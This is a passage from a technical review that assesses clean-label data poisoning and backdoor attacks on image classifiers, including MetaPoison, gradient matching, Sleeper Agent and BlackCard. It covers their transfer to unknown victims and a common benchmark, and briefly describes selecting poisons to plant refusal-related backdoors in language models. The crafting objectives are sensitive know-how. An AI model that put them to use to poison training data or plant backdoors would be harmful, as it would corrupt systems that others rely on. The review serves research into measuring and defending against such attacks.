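A real attacker also cannot usually choose the exact photograph that the victim will classify. Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether poison could work for an object rather than one picture, using photographs of cars taken from all sides. With the number of poisons kept at five, averaging the features of five views instead of using one raised the success rate on unseen views by more than 16 percentage points, to almost 50%.

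### Poison for networks trained from scratch

Feature collision and the polytope attacks need a feature space that exists before the victim starts training. A network trained from scratch builds its features as it goes along, partly from the poison. MetaPoison, the attack of Huang and colleagues, therefore tries to steer the training process. Starting from a partly trained surrogate with weights $\theta_0$, the attacker simulates two training steps on the clean data $D_c$ and the poison $D_p$:

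$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{train}(D_c \cup D_p;\, \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{train}(D_c \cup D_p;\, \theta_1)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of each step. The attacker then adjusts the poison in whatever direction lowers $L_{adv}(x_t, y_{adv}; \theta_2)$, the loss for giving the target the false label. Two steps are a tiny part of a real training run, but looking further ahead costs more and ties the poison more closely to one particular run. Huang and colleagues averaged the adjustment over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, and restarted each one with new random weights when it reached the end. The poison had to be useful to networks of any age and starting point, which gives some reason to expect it to work on a network that the attacker has never seen.

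With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Poison crafted on ResNet20 transferred to two quite different architectures more than 70% of the time, but poison crafted on one of them, VGG13, did much worse on ResNet20. An attacker could discover such differences without access to the victim by crafting poison on each available network and testing it on the others.

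Huang and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a classifier on customers' data without revealing the architecture or training procedure. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with some poisoned dog images, and at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, more than 15% of the attacks made the service label a chosen bird image as a dog. The estimate comes from only 20 trained models, so a rate of 15% would have a standard error of about 8 points. The test was black-box for the network and its training, but the experimenters knew the entire clean training set because they supplied it.

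MetaPoison was too expensive for larger collections. Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet with it would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor, against less than four hours for their own method, gradient matching. The attacker would like each training step to move the weights in the direction that lowers $L_{adv}$, so they alter the poisons until the step that these images produce points as nearly as possible in that direction. The quantity to minimise is

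$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{adv};\theta),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i;\theta) \big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{adv};\theta)\big\| \cdot \big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i;\theta)\big\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, $P$ is the number of poisons and $\Delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$. Training on these correctly labelled dog images then updates the victim network's weights in much the same way as training it to label a particular otter as a dog.

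Geiping and colleagues proved that if the angle between the training gradient and the gradient of the attacker's loss stays below 90 degrees throughout training, and the steps are small enough, each step also lowers the attacker's loss. However, the attacker calculates this angle on a surrogate with fixed weights and cannot check that it stays small on the victim. In a poisoned ResNet-18, the average angle stayed below 90 degrees throughout training, whereas in clean training it was above 90 degrees.

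The victim's training recipe could still make the attack less likely to succeed. Developers often shift, crop and flip training pictures at random, a practice called data augmentation. Gradient matching succeeded in every trial against a network trained without augmentation but in only 32.5% of trials against one trained with it. That rate rose to 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while crafting the poison. An attacker who doesn't know the recipe can include common augmentations as a precaution but cannot anticipate every one.

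Geiping and colleagues also measured transfer between architectures, using 100 trials per setting, a 1% poisoning rate and a perturbation bound of 8. Their results show the strengths and limits of an ensemble.

| Surrogates used to craft the poison | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% |

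Adding three more copies of ResNet-18 did not improve the attack on VGG11, just as a surrogate that computes $2x_1$ adds nothing to one that computes $x_1$. A mixed ensemble raised the success rate to 35%, but it included VGG11, so this result shows what an attacker gains by guessing the right architecture. It is not evidence that variety alone would make the attack work against an architecture outside the ensemble.

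Geiping and colleagues also tested Cloud AutoML with a poisoned ImageNet. The service ranked the false label first in one of five runs and among its top five labels in all of them. They tried only one target and used a perturbation bound of 32, four times as large as in the table, so the test shows that such an attack can succeed but gives little idea how often.

Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, reported much higher success rates for a related method that needs less computation. Their attacker works out which change of weights would favour the false label, then alters the poison so that this change also lowers the loss on the poison. In their tests, it succeeded 97.8% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and more than 80% of the time overall when the attacker did not. They consider knowledge of the architecture a mild assumption,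 because only a limited number of designs are accurate enough to use and an attacker who guesses at random may still pick a similar one. That is plausible for the ResNet and VGG networks they tested, but the repeated failures on GoogLeNet suggest that a victim with a less common design would be considerably safer.

### Backdoors without a visible trigger

Gradient matching can also plant a backdoor. The attack of Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, leaves the trigger out of the training pictures altogether, so someone who inspects them will find neither a strange patch nor a wrong label. The attacker adds the trigger, a small coloured patch $p$, only to pictures that the finished model will classify. The attacker's loss is now an average over all images of a source class $D_s$:

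$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_s}\big[L(F(x+p;\,\theta),\, y_t)\big]$$

where $F$ is the network and $y_t$ the label that the attacker wants. The poisons come from the class $y_t$, and the attacker again tries to make their combined gradient point in the same direction as the gradient of $L_{adv}$.

Two additions make the poison less dependent on one surrogate's weights. The attacker chooses to poison the training images with the largest gradients, which have the most influence on learning. The attacker also retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data several times while crafting the poison, so that the poison is fitted to a network trained on poisoned data, as the victim's will be. Souri and colleagues found that retraining often raised the success rate by more than 20%.

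With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16, the patch made ResNet-18 misclassify 85% of source-class images, MobileNetV2 73% and VGG11 75%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. With 50 poisons instead of 500, the rate on ResNet-18 fell to 25%. The surrogate and the victim had the same architecture in all these tests, so these are grey-box rates, not black-box ones. Souri and colleagues report that the attack also works across architectures.

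### Attacks that claim to need no knowledge

A few attacks supposedly avoid the problem of the unknown victim. In 2020, Guo and Liu, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, called their BlackCard attack "knowledge-oblivious", meaning that the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, weights or training data. The attacker starts with a pre-trained model for the same task and trains it further to give the target the base image's label. This produces a corrupted copy, $A$. They then look for a poison that satisfies four demands at once:

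$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|x - x_b\|^2 + \alpha\Big( \big(1 - A_b(x)\big)^2 - \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_b)\|^2 + \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\|^2 \Big)$$

$A_b(x)$ is the probability that the corrupted copy assigns to the base label, $\phi$ gives the features in the original pre-trained model, and $\alpha$ balances the terms. The poison should look like the base image, and the corrupted copy should classify it as the base class. But its features should be like the target's and unlike the base image's, so that the victim learns to connect the target's features with the base label.

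BlackCard is thus another surrogate attack, one that includes a feature-collision term. The attacker needs a suitable model and must know the victim's task and list of labels. Guo and Liu used models from public repositories or built their own for the same standard datasets, so the surrogate had probably been trained on much the same images as the victim.

Their main target was a picture of a plain black card, which they tried to make the victim assign to each class in turn. With several poisons, the attack succeeded every time on all six tasks. With one poison, it succeeded at least 98% of the time on five tasks but only 10.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. That is about the rate expected from an attack with no effect, because an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 classifier already assigns the card to one of its ten classes, and the attempt targeting that class would count as a success.

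A black card is also an unusually easy target, because a training set of animals and vehicles contains nothing similar that would keep the network classifying it correctly. Guo and Liu also show successful attacks on other targets, including some from the training datasets, but their headline success rates are for the card.

The attack's success also depended on how good the surrogate was relative to the victim. When the surrogate was 98% accurate at reading handwritten digits and the victim only 83%, the victim's confidence in the false label was below 10%. When the accuracies were reversed, it was about 99% or more. Guo and Liu explain that a weaker victim may not learn the features the poison relies on, so they recommend a surrogate no better than the victim. They argue that this is easy to arrange because users tend to choose the best model available. They may be right, but the attacker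 still has to guess how accurate the victim is, even though the attack supposedly requires no knowledge of the victim.

The plain trigger backdoor uses no surrogate, so it comes closer than surrogate-based attacks to needing no knowledge of the network. It works on different networks because the trigger reliably predicts the label, and almost any classifier that lowers its training loss will learn to use it. *Poison Frogs* cites a 2017 attack of this type that needed only about 50 training examples. But the attacker has to control the labels as well as the pictures, and must later present the trigger to the model. Someone who posts pictures that the victim's staff will label cannot control the labels, and presenting the trigger may be impossible at a luggage scanner or a staffed passport desk.

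### Learning from the victim's answers

An attacker who can see the victim's outputs might do without a surrogate. Gradient-free methods try one version of the poison, observe the result, make a change and try again. For a poison $p$, a direction of change $u$ and a small step $h$, the attacker can estimate how much a change helps from

$$\frac{L_{adv}(p + hu) - L_{adv}(p)}{h}$$

with no access to the weights. The method treats the whole of training as a machine with an input and an output, so differences in architecture do not matter.

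Each value of $L_{adv}$ requires a newly trained model. A poisoner who sends a thousand queries to the same model learns about only one version of the poison, because that model was trained on no other. Testing a change to each colour value of a single CIFAR-10 picture separately would take 3,072 retrainings, plus one for comparison. Testing random combinations of changes can reduce this number, but random variation between training runs may then hide the small effect that the attacker is trying to measure.

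This is why the method needs a victim that retrains repeatedly and soon shows the result. Suppose a poisoner needed 1,000 rounds, the upper end of what NIST reports for evasion queries. Against a model retrained daily, the attack would take about two years and nine months. If a company trains its model only once from a web crawl, the attacker gets no second round. The attacker could use the current model's answers to build a surrogate that imitates it, but the attack would again depend on the poison transferring to the next model.

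Recommendation systems suit the method better, since many of them learn continually from what users do and show their recommendations to anyone with an account. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) describes an attack on systems that predict which item a user will choose next, and it does not require details of the target system in advance. According to the paper, earlier poisoning research had dealt almost entirely with attackers who could see the architecture, and with continuous data such as images and sound. Methods that adjust pixels slightly along a gradient do not apply directly to recommendation systems, because a fake user either clicks on an item or does not.

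### Transfer in work from 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues still listed transfer between models in black-box settings as a problem for future research, along with making poison survive repeated retraining on new data. Researchers have since reported transfer with almost no loss of effectiveness in some experiments, but the attackers in those experiments had more power than ones who alter a few correctly labelled pictures.

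Some backdoors send triggered images to several different classes instead of one. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) uses a surrogate to prepare such an attack, and compares surrogates that match the victim's set-up with surrogates that have a different architecture or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). The results differed by at most 3.28%, and by less than 1% in 18 of 25 configurations. The experiments varied the surrogate but not the victim, so they are evidence that the choice of surrogate hardly matters for that victim, and weaker evidence about victims in general. The result is unsurprising, because the attacker also has a trigger to present and plain backdoors carry over well to other networks.

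*Osmosis Distillation* (2026) describes an attack through distilled datasets, which are small synthetic collections that stand in for much larger ones. The attacker hides a second task in such a dataset and publishes it, and a model fine-tuned on it also learns the attacker's task. To make the data, the attacker follows the path that a surrogate's weights take during training, an idea close to gradient matching. Poison crafted on a ResNet-18 had a success rate of 98.81% on another ResNet-18 and 97.90% on a DenseNet-121. This drop is much smaller than the one Geiping and colleagues measured between ResNet-18 and VGG11, from 45% to 8%. But the attacker in *Osmosis Distillation* supplies the whole fine-tuning dataset, whereas the attacker in Geiping and colleagues' work could alter only 1% of the images.

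Transfer also matters for language models, because an attacker may not know which model a developer will fine-tune. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) uses one model, LLaMA-3-8B, to select sets of training examples to poison, then measures how well those sets plant a backdoor in nine other models, compared with sets chosen at random. For backdoors that affect refusal and compliance, the advantage over random sets was similar across model families. The paper also tests a simpler method, which scores each example separately by its estimated influence on a model. For every model tested, scores from at least one other model produced a better set than the model's own scores. Knowing the victim therefore gave no advantage with this method, which suggests that the scores are a poor guide to what makes a set of poisons effective. These comparisons use the model's loss on triggered inputs, and a lower loss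 does not show how many more attacks would succeed.

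## Do published attacks still work under one common test?

Most of the success rates in the previous section come from tests that the attacks' inventors designed. These tests differed in the network, the amount of poison, the size of the changes and the way the victim trained. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated several of them under common conditions, in a study that first appeared in June 2020 and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. One of the five researchers, Tom Goldstein, had helped develop two of the attacks they tested, feature collision and convex polytope.

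### Four attacks in their original settings

The other two attacks were backdoors with correct labels. In the clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker alters each picture so that a network struggles to recognise it, then adds a small patch, which the network learns to rely on. In the hidden-trigger attack, the poison pictures show no patch, but their features inside a network are nearly the same as those of patched pictures from another class.

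Schwarzschild and colleagues began by recreating one of the main tests from each original paper:

| Attack | Victim | Poison | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | a variant of AlexNet, a 2012 design, already trained on CIFAR-10 and then trained further on the same images | 50 pictures, no fixed limit on changes | 92% |
| Convex polytope | a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with its last layer retrained on 500 CIFAR-10 images | 5 pictures, bound of 25.5 | 88% |
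| Clean-label backdoor | a narrow ResNet trained from scratch | 500 pictures, bound of 16, 3×3-pixel patch | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | another AlexNet variant, with its last layer retrained on all of CIFAR-10 | 800 pictures, bound of 16, 8×8-pixel patch | 69% |

Each rate comes from 100 trials with randomly chosen targets and classes, more trials than in the original attack papers. The hidden-trigger rate was 59% in the first version of the study.

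Some of these settings are unrealistic. In the feature-collision test, the victim model had already trained on clean copies of all the images, and the attacker could alter the dataset only for the last 20 passes through it. An outsider who posts images on the web would rarely be in that position.

### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one part of each test and kept the rest the same. The table shows the success rates in per cent, with standard errors of at most 5 percentage points.

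| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Augmentation, ordinary optimiser | 51 | 12 or 19 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Separate pre-training data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
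| Unseen architecture | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Mirrored target | 7 | 40 | – | – |

**Ordinary training.** Feature collision and the polytope attack were originally tested on networks trained without data augmentation and with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Image classifiers are more often trained with augmentation and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a simpler optimiser. With both changes, feature collision's success rate fell to 51%. The polytope attack's fell to 19% according to the study's main text, or 12% according to its appendix.

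Schwarzschild and colleagues blame the optimiser as well as the augmentation. Their figures support this for the polytope attack, which did much better with Adam (37%), but not for feature collision, which did slightly worse with it. The evidence that augmentation weakens attacks is clearer. The original hidden-trigger test already used the ordinary optimiser, and the attack still fell from 69% to 11% once the victim's pre-training included augmentation. This is probably because augmentation makes a network more accurate and so harder to mislead about a particular picture. It raised the accuracy of a clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 95%, a gain few developers would give up.

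Feature collision almost stopped working when a ResNet-18 replaced the AlexNet variant, and the hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell to 18%. The attacker presumably crafted the poison on a ResNet-18 too, since a separate test covered networks unfamiliar to the attacker. The AlexNet variant in the original feature-collision test classified only 74% of clean test images correctly, so the 92% success rate was against a network that few people would have used by 2020.

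**Smaller changes to the pictures.** A bound of 8 limits how far the attacker can move a picture's features, and it reduced feature collision to 7% and the clean-label backdoor to 10%. The polytope attack lost only 8 points and the hidden-trigger attack 10. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance with 100 trials, so they don't support Schwarzschild and colleagues' claim that the bound significantly weakened every attack. The polytope attack's very noisy pictures seem to have been largely unnecessary, at least when the attacker knew the network.

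**Separate data for pre-training.** The original transfer-learning tests pre-trained and fine-tuned the victim on the same image dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead pre-trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 different classes, and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. They report that this made the three transfer-learning attacks more effective. The proper baseline is the other ResNet-18 victims, not the original rates of 92% and 69%. Success rose from 4% to 16% for feature collision, from 88% to 100% for the polytope attack, and from 18% to 25% for the hidden-trigger attack, although the last gain could be chance.

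This change therefore makes the test more realistic and the attacker stronger. A network that has never learned to distinguish frogs from ships probably separates their features less firmly, which would make it easier to move a frog across the boundary. Aghakhani and colleagues also found that their attack worked on separate data. When the victim retrained an entire CIFAR-10 network on photographs of cars, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 51% of the time and the older polytope attack 34%.

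The success rates of three of the four attacks fell below 20% against **an unseen architecture**, but the results are not equally good evidence that the attacker's lack of knowledge caused the drop. The polytope attack gives the best evidence. It already worked against a modern network, and its success rate fell from 88% to 16% when the attacker crafted poison on a ResNet-18 and the victim used a MobileNetV2. Feature collision succeeded only 4% of the time against an unseen ResNet-18, but it did no better when the attacker knew that the victim was a ResNet-18, so its drop from 92% came from the choice of victim network.

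The 86% success rate for the clean-label backdoor is not a new result. The attack's original test already used different networks for crafting the poison and for the victim, so Schwarzschild and colleagues counted it as black-box. With augmentation, the attack worked 1% of the time, and a victim whose network the attacker does not know will normally use augmentation.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) repeats Ambra Demontis and colleagues' explanation that transfer depends on how sensitive the victim model is to small changes in its input, how closely its gradients match the surrogate's, and how much the loss optimised by the attacker varies. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim cannot measure how closely the gradients match.

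A targeted attacker often won't know exactly which picture the victim will classify. The researchers could not photograph the objects in CIFAR-10 again, so they mirrored the target image. This reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7% and of the polytope attack to 40%. However, the victim networks had trained without mirrored pictures. A network trained with random flips would treat a picture and its mirror image more alike, so the test may exaggerate the weakness. Attacks prepared for only one view of the target also do worse on this test, a problem that Aghakhani and colleagues reduced by using several views.

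The size of the trigger patch affects how often a backdoor attack succeeds. The hidden-trigger attack worked 69% of the time with its original 8×8 patch, which covers about 6% of a CIFAR-10 picture, but only 33% with a 5×5 patch and 20% with a 3×3 patch. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 86% with its original 3×3 patch to 97% at 5×5 and 100% at 8×8. The pattern on the patch can matter even more than its size. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell to 2% when it used the hidden-trigger attack's patch, shrunk to 3×3. When two backdoor methods are tested with different patches, the difference in their results may therefore come from the patches rather than the methods.

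### The benchmark

These experiments show how fragile each attack is, but not which attack is best, because the starting points still differ. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore designed a benchmark that tests every attack on the same 100 combinations of target and poison pictures. It limits perturbations to 8 and lets backdoor attacks use any 5×5 patch.

In the CIFAR-10 transfer-learning test, the victim starts with a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and trains only the last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker has one ResNet-18. The victim uses that same network in the white-box setting, and a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2 in the black-box setting. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains a new network on all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Both tests therefore have a poisoning rate of 1%, and in both the victim uses augmentation and the ordinary optimiser.

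The final benchmark added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, and a second dataset, TinyImageNet, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images. The results below are success rates in per cent, mainly from the public leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10, transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet, transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
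|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 or 32 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 1.67 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The published results contain a few inconsistencies. The black-box rate for feature collision on TinyImageNet is 32% on the leaderboard but 2% in the paper's appendix, which could be a typing error in either place. The appendix also has lower CIFAR-10 transfer results for four attacks, carried over from the first version. The published from-scratch average for the hidden-trigger attack is 2.67%, but the three results behind it (0%, 4% and 1%) average 1.67%. These inconsistencies don't change the overall findings, except perhaps for feature collision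 on TinyImageNet.

Bullseye Polytope is the clearest example of how much an attack's measured success depends on the test. On CIFAR-10, it succeeds 85% of the time against a known network, 8.5% against unfamiliar architectures and 2.33% against networks trained from scratch.

Even the 8.5% success rate includes some successes that need no attack. The clean black-box networks classified about 77% of test images correctly. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, an unpoisoned network would give a random target the attacker's chosen label about 2.5% of the time. The black-box rates of 6.5% to 9.5% are therefore only about 4 to 7 percentage points above this baseline.

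Most of the drop in attack success comes from not knowing the weights. Bullseye Polytope's success rate had already fallen to 10% on a second ResNet-18 with different weights, and switching to another architecture barely lowered it further. The original polytope attack showed a similar pattern in the first version of the benchmark, succeeding 24% of the time on the known network, 7% on the second ResNet-18 and 4.5% on other architectures. A company that trains its own feature extractor would be fairly safe from this attacker even if it published the architecture. A company that freezes a publicly downloadable network and trains only the last layer is much closer to the 85% case, and the survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning other people's models is common.

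The effects of the separate changes also do not simply add up, and testing one change at a time cannot reveal how they interact. The polytope attack lost 8 points under the tighter bound and gained 12 with separate pre-training data, but it reached only 33% in the white-box benchmark, which combines both changes with augmentation and a larger fine-tuning set.

### Are the attacks weak, or is the test too hard?

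In their first abstract, Schwarzschild and colleagues attributed the impressive results in earlier papers "in large part" to inconsistent experimental design and said that existing methods fail in realistic settings. In the published abstract, they wrote more cautiously that it remains unclear how dangerous the methods are, because nobody has tested them in consistent or realistic settings. The milder wording fits the final results better. In the first version, no attack had a success rate above 24% on the transfer-learning tests or 4% on any network trained from scratch, but the two newer attacks added later did far better in at least one setting.

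Gradient matching is the best evidence that the early failures were specific to particular attacks. It was designed for victims that train from scratch, and it reached 26% success where every older method stayed below 3%. Geiping and colleagues had measured a higher average, 29.67%, on the same benchmark. Most of the difference comes from MobileNetV2, where they recorded 36% and the benchmark's own run recorded 25%. A gap of that size could be chance. When they used six surrogates that included all three victim architectures, their average rose to 40.67%.

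They also compared several poisoning methods in one framework, using victims trained from scratch. On a six-layer network with a bound of 32, Bullseye Polytope's objective worked 79% of the time and feature collision's 53%. On a ResNet-18 with a bound of 16, these rates fell to about 4% and 1%, while gradient matching achieved 90%. Methods that copy features can therefore succeed against a victim trained from scratch when the network is small and large changes are allowed. Their near-zero scores on CIFAR-10 apply to deeper networks and smaller changes.

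This may help explain Bullseye Polytope's surprising 44% success rate against from-scratch training on TinyImageNet. That test used a VGG16 network, and the attacker crafted the poison on the same architecture. The clean VGG16 was also a poor classifier, with 59% accuracy, and a network that often makes low-confidence predictions may be easier to push towards a wrong answer. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that their attack beat gradient matching here by 12 percentage points, although they designed it for transfer learning. But with only 25 trials, the difference is 11 successes against 8, which is far too small to rank the two attacks.

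Their other results give a better reason to think the benchmark understates the black-box danger. In their own tests, the attacker used 12 to 18 surrogates, while the benchmark provides one. The tighter perturbation bound probably matters less. In a shorter run of the attack with many surrogates, reducing the bound from 25.5 to just under 8 lowered the success rate only from 42.5% to 33%. That is still far above 8.5%, although the victims and training data also differed between the two tests.

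Schwarzschild and colleagues found similar evidence themselves when they varied the number of surrogates and poisons in the transfer-learning test. These are the black-box success rates in per cent:

| Poisons among 2,500 images | Feature collision, one surrogate | Feature collision, several | Convex polytope, one surrogate | Convex polytope, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 19.5 | 8 | 22 |
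| 100 | 5 | 33 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 250 | 17 | 69 | 5 | 37 |

They comment that a larger budget almost always brought only small gains. This is true of the backdoors and mostly true of attacks with a single surrogate, but the success rate of feature collision with several surrogates rose from 6% with 25 poisons to 69% with 250. An attacker who uses several networks and can add many poisons is therefore a much greater threat than the main benchmark suggests. However, the 69% is unrealistic because each class in this test has only 250 images, so the attacker has altered every example of one class.

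The same experiment contradicted a claim in the polytope paper. Zhu and colleagues had found that feature collision on several networks produced visibly altered pictures and that their own method beat it. With the same strict bound on both attacks and 100 or more poisons, feature collision did better than the polytope attack against unfamiliar networks. On the known network, the ranking changed with the number of poisons. The polytope attack was ahead with 25, but feature collision won by 93% to 49% with 250.

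Another objection is that CIFAR-10 is a poor stand-in for the data companies use. Its pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which gives an attacker few values to alter. Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on poisoned ImageNet pictures with the benchmark's perturbation bound, and their attack succeeded 80% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. On CIFAR-10, the same method succeeded 45% of the time at a rate of 1%. The larger pictures may partly explain the difference, but ImageNet also has far more classes, and its classifiers make more mistakes. The comparison shows that a low score on CIFAR-10 is not a safe upper limit on an attack's success with other data. It doesn't show that black-box attacks are easier on large datasets, because the attacker knew the architecture in both cases.

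Some of the changes also give the attacker a different problem. Aghakhani and colleagues describe training from scratch as much harder for attacks meant for transfer learning, so an attack that fails there may still work against a company that only retrains the last layer of a public model. The perturbation bound matters only if someone looks at the images. If a company trains on scraped images without checking them, the attacker can exceed the bound of 8, and can even use an implausible label if it comes from the attacker's own caption. The benchmark excludes ordinary backdoors with wrong labels, which are among the most reliable attacks, so its low backdoor scores apply only to the two clean-label methods.

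Augmentation is different because it is normal practice, and people use it whatever the attacker wants. An attack that fails against augmentation is weak in practice until someone adapts the attack to it, as Geiping and colleagues did with gradient matching. The reproduced attacks were not adapted this way, so their failure under augmentation is a fair criticism of the methods as published, but it does not prove that augmentation protects a victim.

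### Has later work adopted the benchmark?

A June 2026 copy of the benchmark's leaderboard lists only the six attacks in the 2021 paper. It omits even the 40.67% that Geiping and colleagues reported for gradient matching with mixed surrogates. To add an attack, researchers must publish the poisoned datasets for all 100 trials. This sensible rule lets others check the result without making the poison again, but it means more work for the submitter.

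Researchers still use parts of the benchmark. Xu and colleagues, in a paper revised in September 2026, took three of its attacks and its transfer-learning set-up, including the network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and the same 250 images per class. But they trained networks from scratch for 40 passes through the data, while the benchmark uses 200, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. They also tested only white-box attackers. They explain in a footnote that they want to measure the strongest threat a defender could face, and cite the benchmark as evidence that attacks perform severely worse when attackers rely on surrogates. That is a reasonable choice for a defender, but the results add no evidence about black-box attacks.

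Papers on defences depart from common conditions for a different reason. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tests a defence against seven backdoor attacks on the fine-tuning data and sets up each one according to its original paper, by default with 20% of the target class poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues criticised this practice because it gives each attack the conditions that suit it. It is more defensible when testing a defence, since stopping an attack that was already failing would prove little. But the results cannot show which attack is the most dangerous, or whether an outsider could place that much poison. *SAGE* (2026), which uses verified examples to clean poisoned training data, also cites the benchmark, so defence researchers at least still know of it.

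Some recent work repeats the older faults. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) cite the benchmark as a reason for standardised evaluation, then test backdoors on small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes. They use three older, simpler classifiers, none of them a deep network. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images, always targeted the same class and used one random seed. The attacks succeeded at least 96.7% of the time in every test, even with 5% poison, so the experiment cannot show how little an attacker would need. They intended the study as a simple baseline for students and practitioners, and it does show that a backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. However, it does not estimate the risk to a deep network trained on data that an outsider can only slightly influence.

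## What does an average success rate hide?

Papers on targeted poisoning usually summarise each test as a single percentage. How informative that percentage is depends on the number of separate trials and on how the experimenter chose the targets.

### Error bars for attacks

If an attack succeeds in a share $p$ of $N$ independent trials, its standard error, the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one, is

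$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A measured success rate of 70% has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points with 10 trials, 6.5 with 50 and 4.6 with 100. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so seven successes in ten trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to almost 100%. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the original hidden-trigger paper showed only ten trials on CIFAR-10, while the feature-collision paper used 30 per experiment and the polytope paper used 50.

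The standard error formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Geiping and colleagues report a standard error of zero for gradient matching against networks trained without augmentation, because the attack succeeded on all ten targets. An attack that worked on only 74% of all possible targets would still succeed on ten out of ten about one time in twenty. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this problem by setting $p$ to one half whenever an attack has fewer than five successes or failures, which gives an error of 5 points for 100 trials. By that standard, the from-scratch scores in their CIFAR-10 benchmark, which range from 0.67% to 2.33%, are too close together to rank the attacks.

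### Repeated trials on the same network

The formula also assumes that each trial is an independent draw. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that the feature-collision and polytope papers reused the same pre-trained models for every trial. In transfer learning, the frozen layers determine how close the target's features are to the poison's, so if a network separates frogs from ships badly, all the attacks on it become easier. Fifty attacks on one network measure that network's vulnerability fairly well, but they are a sample of one for estimating the risk to a company that uses a different network. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead picked the network for each trial at random from ten trained copies of the same architecture. This is a clear improvement, but ten copies made with one training recipe cover few of the networks a real victim might use.

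Retraining many victims on the same poison has a similar limit. In their own experiments, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random target cases, crafted poison for each and trained eight new victims on it, which makes 80 trainings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how much such repetition helps when a language model answers each test question several times, and the same reasoning applies here. Let $x$ be the true success rate for a given target and $\sigma^2$ the variance between trainings for that target. With $n$ targets and $K$ trainings each, the variance of the average is

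$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Repeating the training for the same targets reduces the error from training randomness, but not the error from the choice of targets. Suppose the true success rates for different targets are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Training once for each of 80 targets then gives the average a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, while training eight times for each of ten targets gives 10.2 points. Even unlimited retraining for those ten targets would leave a standard error of 9.1 points. Using more targets takes more work, because the experimenter has to craft new poison for each one.

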